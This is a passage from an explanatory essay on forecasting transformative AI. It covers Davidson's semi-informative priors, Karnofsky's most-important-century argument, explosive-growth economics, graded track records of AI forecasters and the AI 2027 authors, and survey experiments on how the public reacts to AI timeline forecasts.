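| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1070 | 1.4% |
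| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 1/3070 | 0.5% |

The table helps to answer a common objection, that people have tried to build AGI for decades and failed. Those failures should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the forecast of someone who expected the work to take centuries. With p = 1/1000, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. To put the chance of AGI within 15 years below 1%, a forecaster has to start from the view that, as of 1956, AGI was as likely as not to take more than 1,400 years, and the record of failure since then can't justify that starting view.

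A skeptic might reply that counting should start in 5000 BC rather than 1956, because people have tried to automate their work since the beginning of civilization. With p = 1/300, the earlier start lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%. Davidson reached the lower figure by giving early years less weight, since a year in the Bronze Age contained much less technological progress than a year in the 20th century. Weighted by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern ones. If every year counted equally, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would be only about 0.2%.

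### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had put into AI. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of American research as a whole, so it counts as about 2.5 ordinary years.

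This multiplies both the past failures and the future opportunities by 2.5. The past 70 years count as about 174 and the next 15 as about 37, but the 299 in the formula stays the same. The chance of AGI within 15 years is then 37 ÷ 510, or about 7%, instead of 4%. With Laplace's p = 1/2, the answer would hardly change, because his estimate depends almost entirely on the ratio of future years to past ones.

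Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. Falling prices and rising budgets produce many such increases every year, and his central estimate for 2036 rose to 15%. But part of this rise came from giving half the weight to versions that ignore most of the 20th century's failures. These versions start counting only when AI systems became large, some of them at roughly the amount of computation a human brain performs in two weeks.

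Davidson combined the three measures by giving each a starting weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then moved weight toward the versions that had made AGI's absence in 2020 least surprising. This gave the central estimates that Karnofsky used: 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%).

Davidson's 8% estimate for 2036 needs adjusting today. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. The lower figure keeps his 2021 assumptions about future research and spending on computation, so faster growth in either than he assumed would raise it.

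### Objections to the trials

The answer depends heavily on p, and the evidence for any particular value is thin. Davidson consulted four reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years, but this list leaves out the fields that are still trying. He allowed for this by choosing 1/300, which gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first century of research. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. If history contains two technological changes on AGI's scale, p should be below about 1/130. If scientists are pursuing ten such technologies at once, a p above 1/100 for each would predict more revolutions than people expect.

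Davidson thought all of these arguments were weak and that a reasonable person could arrive at numbers three times higher or lower. In the table above, raising the number from 1/300 to 1/100 doubles the chance of AGI, and lowering it to 1/1000 cuts the chance by about two thirds.

The definition of a trial is also disputed. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, denied that AGI research has a clear-cut "first trial" or that anyone could give it a sensible probability, and called the result "useless". A forecaster can easily answer half of this objection by asking instead how many years AGI research seemed likely to need when it began, which is a hard question but a meaningful one. The other half is more serious, because the method assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. But nobody could have built AGI in 1957,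 and a breakthrough one year can make success more likely the next.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020). He trusted such a simple model more for estimating the median date than the chance of early success. Many projects have almost no chance of succeeding at first, then enter a period in which success is likely. A model that treats the first year as the most promising will be most wrong about the early years, and AGI by 2036 would be a relatively early success.

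Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%, which made success less likely in the early decades and more likely later. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. But this version does not specify how many achievements are already complete. If a forecaster knows that three independent achievements are still missing and gives each Laplace's 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three is only 0.8%. A skeptic who thinks AI still lacks both a model of the world and the ability to plan could use this argument, but would have to show that AI really lacks these abilities and that progress on one would not help with the other.

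Some of the academics who reviewed the report objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. The range of 1% to 18% conveys that uncertainty better than 8% does, though even 1% is far higher than one in a million.

Davidson argues that this method, though generous, would not give a decent chance to the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn lead into gold, because the inputs would be very different from those for AGI. Alchemists failed for many centuries, few people still work on the problem, and experts have good reasons to think it impossible. AGI can sound as strange as alchemy and still have a much higher starting probability, because it is a central aim of a large and growing field, most experts consider it possible in principle, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist.

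### The odds against the most important century

One could reasonably give a much lower prior to Karnofsky's larger claim, that the present century is the most important one. He thought transformative AI was about two-thirds likely to arrive by 2100. If it does, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives at least a one-third chance that humans are replaced and at least a one-sixth chance that both outcomes occur. Karnofsky rounded this to a 15–30% chance that his larger claim is true, depending on what "most important" means.

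The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known argument against such claims in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He considers the chance of being among the most important people, but Karnofsky restates the argument in terms of centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If their future is as long as their past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior probability that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

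A skeptic can use this to cast doubt on transformative AI itself. By Karnofsky's estimates, if transformative AI arrives by 2100, this century has at least a 25% chance of being the most important in the fullest sense. If the chance that this century is the most important in that sense is only 1 in 1,000, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is at most four times that, or 0.4%.

Karnofsky admitted that this came close to his own biggest hesitation. He replied that people know more about some centuries than others. If humanity has billions of years ahead, everyone alive today is among the earliest humans, and early events have more time to shape what follows. For most of the past, populations were tiny and technology hardly accumulated. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and people already have computers and spacecraft. He therefore found it reasonable to give humanity a 10% chance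 of launching a galaxy-wide civilization in the next 100 centuries, an average of 1 in 1,000 per century.

This raises the starting probability at least 10,000-fold from the lowest figure, but getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15% still takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 180. Karnofsky found further evidence in economic history. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. The first programmable computers are also less than a century old. These facts show that the period is unusual, but they don't by themselves show that it is the most important one.

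He also objected that if people always reason this way, those who do live in the most important century will be wrong about it. This is a good reason to let evidence outweigh the prior, but not to reject the prior, since everyone in the other centuries would be right.

The argument is weaker against transformative AI than against Karnofsky's larger claim that this is the most important century, because only one century can be the most important, but many can contain a change as large as the industrial revolution. Someone who accepts the 1 in 1,000 prior can still expect transformative AI by 2100 if they think it probably won't determine the galaxy's future. The 0.4% limit depends on Karnofsky's 25% figure, which a skeptic need not accept.

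### Growth without precedent

Karnofsky thinks AI that automated scientific research could make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more. Skeptics answer that economies do not change that fast. Open Philanthropy reports that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and that this growth seems to be slowing, if it is changing at all. If AI were about to transform everything, one might expect it to have started speeding up the economy already. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable, especially against transformative AI by 2036.

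In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson examined whether "explosive growth" is possible, which he defined as world output growing more than 30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. Growth at the technological frontier has been steady for about 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years.

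One family of economic models explains both facts. For most of history, a richer society could support more people, who had more ideas, which made society richer still. Each round of this loop increased the workforce, tools and technology together. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI that could replace human workers might restore the loop, since companies can use their profits to buy computers that run more AI workers. If an economy doubles its machines and its AI workers, and the extra research makes all of them 10% more productive, output rises to 2.2 times its previous level. That leaves more to invest, so the next doubling can come sooner.

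Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to 12,000 years of economic data. Open Philanthropy says the model projected explosive growth within a couple of decades, and Karnofsky gives the dates as 2043 to 2065. Neither Karnofsky nor Roodman put much weight on those dates. The model handles sudden changes such as the industrial revolution poorly, and researchers still dispute whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped a few times between stable periods. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible, and that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

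Several economists who reviewed his report were more doubtful. Benjamin Jones praised its balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Another reviewer put the chance near zero, because he expected limited demand to hold back growth if productivity rose that quickly. A third accepted that AI could cause explosive growth but questioned how long it would last.

Bottlenecks are one reason rapid growth might not last. Suppose every product requires ten tasks that take equal amounts of work, and AI learns to do nine of them almost for free. Even if all the workers move to the tenth task, output can rise at most tenfold. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about nine years. Growth could then continue only if AI learned the tenth task or people found a way to do without it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will be able to do every task or only nearly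 every task. The record of about 150 years of steady growth cannot settle this, because no earlier technology could do either.

AI could be transformative even if explosive growth of 30% a year is impossible. The industrial revolution raised growth to only a few percent a year. If AI raised the world economy's growth from 3% to 10% a year, the economy would double about every seven years, a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution with growth still far below 30%. The economists' doubts therefore count most against the most dramatic forecasts.

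### How much is left to prove

Davidson's priors make it possible to calculate how strong the other evidence must be to justify Karnofsky's forecasts. The right-hand column uses the bottom of Davidson's ranges.

| Karnofsky's forecast | Ratio needed from Davidson's central estimate | Ratio needed from his low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2036 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 50% by 2060 | 6.7 | 32 |
| two thirds by 2100 | 8 | 38 |

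Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would be enough to get from the central estimates to any of the three forecasts. Raising the updated 2036 estimate from 4.6% to 10% takes a ratio of 2.3. These are ordinary amounts of evidence, but a forecaster still has to find that evidence in what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Someone who knew only what Davidson's isolated person knew should give AGI by 2100 a 20% chance.

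A skeptic who wants to start much lower than 8% must be very sure that Davidson's method is the wrong way to set a prior. Suppose she gives AGI no chance of arriving by 2036 if the method is wrong. If she thinks the method has a one in five chance of being right, her prior for AGI by 2036 is a fifth of 8%, or 1.6%. To get down to 0.1%, she has to give the method no more than a one in 80 chance of being right.

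## How the forecasts and the doubts have turned out

Many shorter-range predictions about AI have come due since Karnofsky published his forecast in 2021. They cannot settle whether transformative AI will arrive by 2060, but they show who expected faster or slower progress than occurred. A fair comparison applies the same standard to believers and skeptics. It counts only predictions made in advance, with a date and an outcome others could check, and it treats an event that comes years early as just as much of a miss as one that comes years late.

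### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds, also tested their accuracy. It had 169 participants, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that came true:

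| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favor. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that treats the results as independent evidence. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The superforecasters may also have been unlucky rather than badly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance sometimes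 happen, and those with a shared cause tend to happen together.

The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Part of their success with AI may therefore come from a general habit of expecting technology to move fast.

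Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two formulas that require no knowledge of the subject, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

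### Eighteen months of faster progress than expected

Superforecasters and experts kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP forecasting panel that August. His forecasts there were more bullish than most, but several still greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

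| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
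| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd expected it to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October this forecast seemed on track. His only forecast that may prove too high is that the leading companies' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year.

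Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that he misread early benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every six months, 2% becomes 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points every six months expects only 10%.

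Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that settles one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies only about a 4% chance in the 21 months after the survey.

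LEAP's panelists came closer, partly because their question was easier. They estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, and Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports 20% by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts gave 81% by 2040 and the bottom quarter 30%. Now that the event has happened, the 2040 forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16 for the median, 0.04 for the top quarter and 0.49 for the bottom quarter, where lower is better. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

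### Forecasters who came close

A group of enthusiasts did much better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

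| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
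| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey participants expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, answering months later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The participants were slightly less prescient than they look when compared with the starting levels, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% at about the time of the survey, and some participants knew this when they answered.

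The participants underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to double or triple, as it had before, and they started from a figure that was already several months old. Even tripling the figure from the end of 2024 would have given only about $19 billion. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. Epoch AI compares this with a complaint it often hears from economists, that technologists overrate the importance of their own technology.

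Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is less surprising given that some people with long timelines, such as Ege Erdil, expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they are good evidence of how close HLMI is. The results of 2025 therefore count against skeptics who expected AI to stall, but they provide almost no evidence for either side of the disagreement between Erdil and people who expect HLMI within a few years.

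### Predictions that came too early

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known failed prediction of the current wave. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

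Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation from a June 2026 interview. He had not expected cheaper scans to lead to so many more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan and hospitals order twice as many scans, they need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still thinks AI is taking over the interpretation of scans, and said that US regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for it. His largest errors were about how hospitals work, and knowing more about neural networks would not have prevented them.

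Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, rates this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, which the Ledger counts as a miss. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was false at the deadline, though Anthropic has since reported passing that share in its own codebase. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That forecast was about nine months too early.

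These records seem to contradict Todd's. Only one of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true, and most of those in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI. But both collect bold public statements, and people who expect little change seldom make headlines by saying so, a selection effect that *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges. Everyone on a panel like LEAP answers the same questions, so its results give a better idea of what informed people believed. The Ledger's one success was a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

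Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. By his account, when they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in 6 to 18 months would have done well. That delay is at most a year, but it can make the wait three times as long. If the same threefold delay applied to a forecast of AGI in three years, AGI would take nine years. Nobody has shown that delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, but we can't rule it out from the leaders' record on promises of a few months.

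Some large predictions are still unresolved. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance to its own, more precise version of that claim. Musk said AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", if not sooner.

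Skeptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he described projections that AGI was near as "widely off the mark". But he was wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 the breakthroughs that followed, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

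### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their minds

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have published their changes of mind more fully than almost any other forecasters. In April 2025 they released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progresses during 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that on the most important points the team tried to describe what they thought most likely.

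The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with 45% left for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance first passes 50%. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. It also denies ever having been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

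The medians did move later for the rest of 2025, and then earlier again. They refer to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

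A new model was one reason for the later dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become about 49, moving superintelligence to the middle of 2029. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

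Coding agents then improved faster than the authors had expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides using newer data, Kokotajlo reduced the length of the tasks he thought AI would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

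By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's and moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. Less than three months later, METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the speed-up put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All of them now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

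### Good updating or instability?

Good forecasters can change their forecasts, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and expects to give it 40% next month has a reason to raise the number today. A long series of changes in the same direction is therefore a sign that the forecaster is reacting too slowly.

By this test, the reversals of 2025 and 2026 look better than Lifland's earlier record. In 2021 his median forecast for AGI was 2060, roughly the same as Karnofsky's. It then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If AGI does not arrive, the passage of time alone should push a median later, so five moves earlier count especially heavily against that record. They happened partly because he had started with a later date to correct for a suspected bias toward early dates among people who work on AI. Judging by his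 later views, he corrected too much.

Forecasters can also react too strongly to news. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts with a probability p, the squares of all her later changes add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time she learns the answer. Suppose she gives an event 45%, drops to 20% and then goes up to 50%. The squares of these changes add up to 0.25² + 0.30², or about 0.15, and learning the answer from 50% will add 0.25 more. The total of 0.40 is well above the 0.25 average for someone who starts at 45%. One case proves little, since news can be unusually dramatic, but a forecaster who exceeds the average on many questions is probably reacting to noise.

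The November revision had a good reason. The forecasters had moved their dates later partly because they expected little acceleration before coding was automated. METR then found a large acceleration, and ignoring it would have been worse than reversing course. The size of the revision is easier to question. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times, in which case AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times if its share stayed about the same. The forecasters also produced one of their new estimates by selecting the runs of their old model that matched METR's figure. Those were the least typical runs of a model that had just failed for reasons they had not established. Their simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on those runs, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

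In August, Kokotajlo had become somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating when coding would be automated gave nearly the same answer. He described them as independent, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and used each to calibrate the same larger model. The three estimates could therefore agree even if the model was wrong about acceleration. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but withdrew the comparison after checking their numbers and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

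A forecaster can give a precise median and still know little about the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. On his example question, about AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad.

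### From benchmarks to transformation

The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, which people often treat as one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he writes that people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, which makes the lack of growth, job losses and changes in daily life more puzzling. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. He and most other forecasters expected this, so it does not count against them. But the second prediction still lacks the kind of direct evidence that now supports the first.

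Radiology is a small example of AI becoming capable without being transformative. AI became useful for reading scans, but hospitals still hired more radiologists. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a social media user who expected the same of mathematics. The user predicted that AI would dominate human mathematicians within five years, but that technology would hardly advance any faster because most modern pure mathematics has no practical use. The first part of that prediction is well on its way to coming true, but a skeptic of transformative AI needs the second part, about the pace of technology, to be right.

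Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench is meant to track AI's ability to do AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A system could match experts on every RE-Bench task and still be unable to run a laboratory. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones.

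Revenue is the main evidence against that view, since customers pay for usefulness and nearly everyone underestimated how much they would pay. But revenue of $100 billion a year is about a tenth of one percent of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion. If it grew tenfold every two years, it would reach 10% of today's world economy in four years. If it grew 30% a year, that would take about 18 years. The revenue figures are therefore mostly evidence about the next few years, and nobody knows how long the fastest growth will last.

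High benchmark scores are stronger evidence for transformative AI the less likely they were without it. Suppose someone gives transformative AI by 2036 a 10% chance, and thinks that scores as high as today's had a 90% chance if it is coming by then and a 60% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose they also think that an economy with no large effects from AI by 2026 had an 80% chance if it is coming and a 95% chance if it is not, a ratio of 0.84. Together, these two observations raise their credence only to about 12%. The first ratio would be larger for someone who had thought such scores very unlikely without transformative AI. Erdil can put it close to 1, because he expected scores to rise anyway. A skeptic who predicted in 2022 that AI would not win Olympiad gold for decades can't now adopt Erdil's position without admitting that something in the original view was wrong.

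Accuracy on short-range questions is little help in deciding whom to believe about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant link between the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction, and all the correlations were close to zero. The result is limited because only some of the questions were about AI and the groups differed little in accuracy. Still, skeptics cannot cite the superforecasters' general record as proof that the risk is low, and the experts' greater accuracy on AI benchmarks does not prove that they are right to worry more about catastrophe.

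More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. A yes would therefore favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.

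## How people react to these forecasts

Most people who hear a forecast about AI see a date or a percentage in the news and quickly decide whether to take it seriously, without looking up the forecaster's record. Researchers have studied these reactions by giving randomly chosen groups different messages about AI and comparing their answers. The results of three large experiments of this kind seem at first to conflict.

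### What a date does

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast put the arrival of this transformative AI in 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast. The respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how much they worried about losing their jobs, and gave their views on several policies.

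Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned or increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast of AI taking jobs. These people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, which had read no forecast, but their policy preferences were the same.

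ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the study's 2060 forecast made people worry more about losing their jobs within a decade than its 2026 forecast did. UC Merced's own announcement of the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), supports only a weaker claim, that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry. For example, if the 2060 forecast had raised worry by 6 points and the 2026 forecast by 4, with a margin of error of 5 points on every comparison, only the first increase would be statistically significant, but the 2-point gap between them could easily be chance. Menon and Zhang do not mention a stronger effect of the 2060 date in their abstract.

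They suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people because it seemed more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. They did not test this, but the reaction would be reasonable. Suppose a listener gives mass job losses from AI a 3% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2060, and thinks experts are twice as likely to predict either outcome when it is true as when it is false. The 2026 forecast raises her estimate from 3% to 6%, and the 2060 forecast raises it from 50% to 67%. She trusts the experts equally in both cases, but the 2060 forecast raises her estimate by almost six times as many percentage points.

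People who doubted the 2026 date also seem to have been right. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the American occupations most exposed to it.

### What a number or a speech does

Expert opinion did change people's beliefs in a second experiment, though not by much. In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another group read the same sentence with 47% instead of 14%. Before and after reading this, both groups estimated the share of jobs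 that AI would replace.

Reading 47% instead of 14% raised the average estimate for ten years ahead by about 3.6 percentage points in Japan and 2.3 in the United States. For one year ahead, the effect was about one point or less in both countries. Even for ten years ahead, 59% of Japanese respondents and 46% of American respondents did not change their answer. Americans who were unsure of their first answer moved about three times as far as those who were confident in it, which is consistent with Bayes' theorem if the confident ones had good reasons for their confidence.

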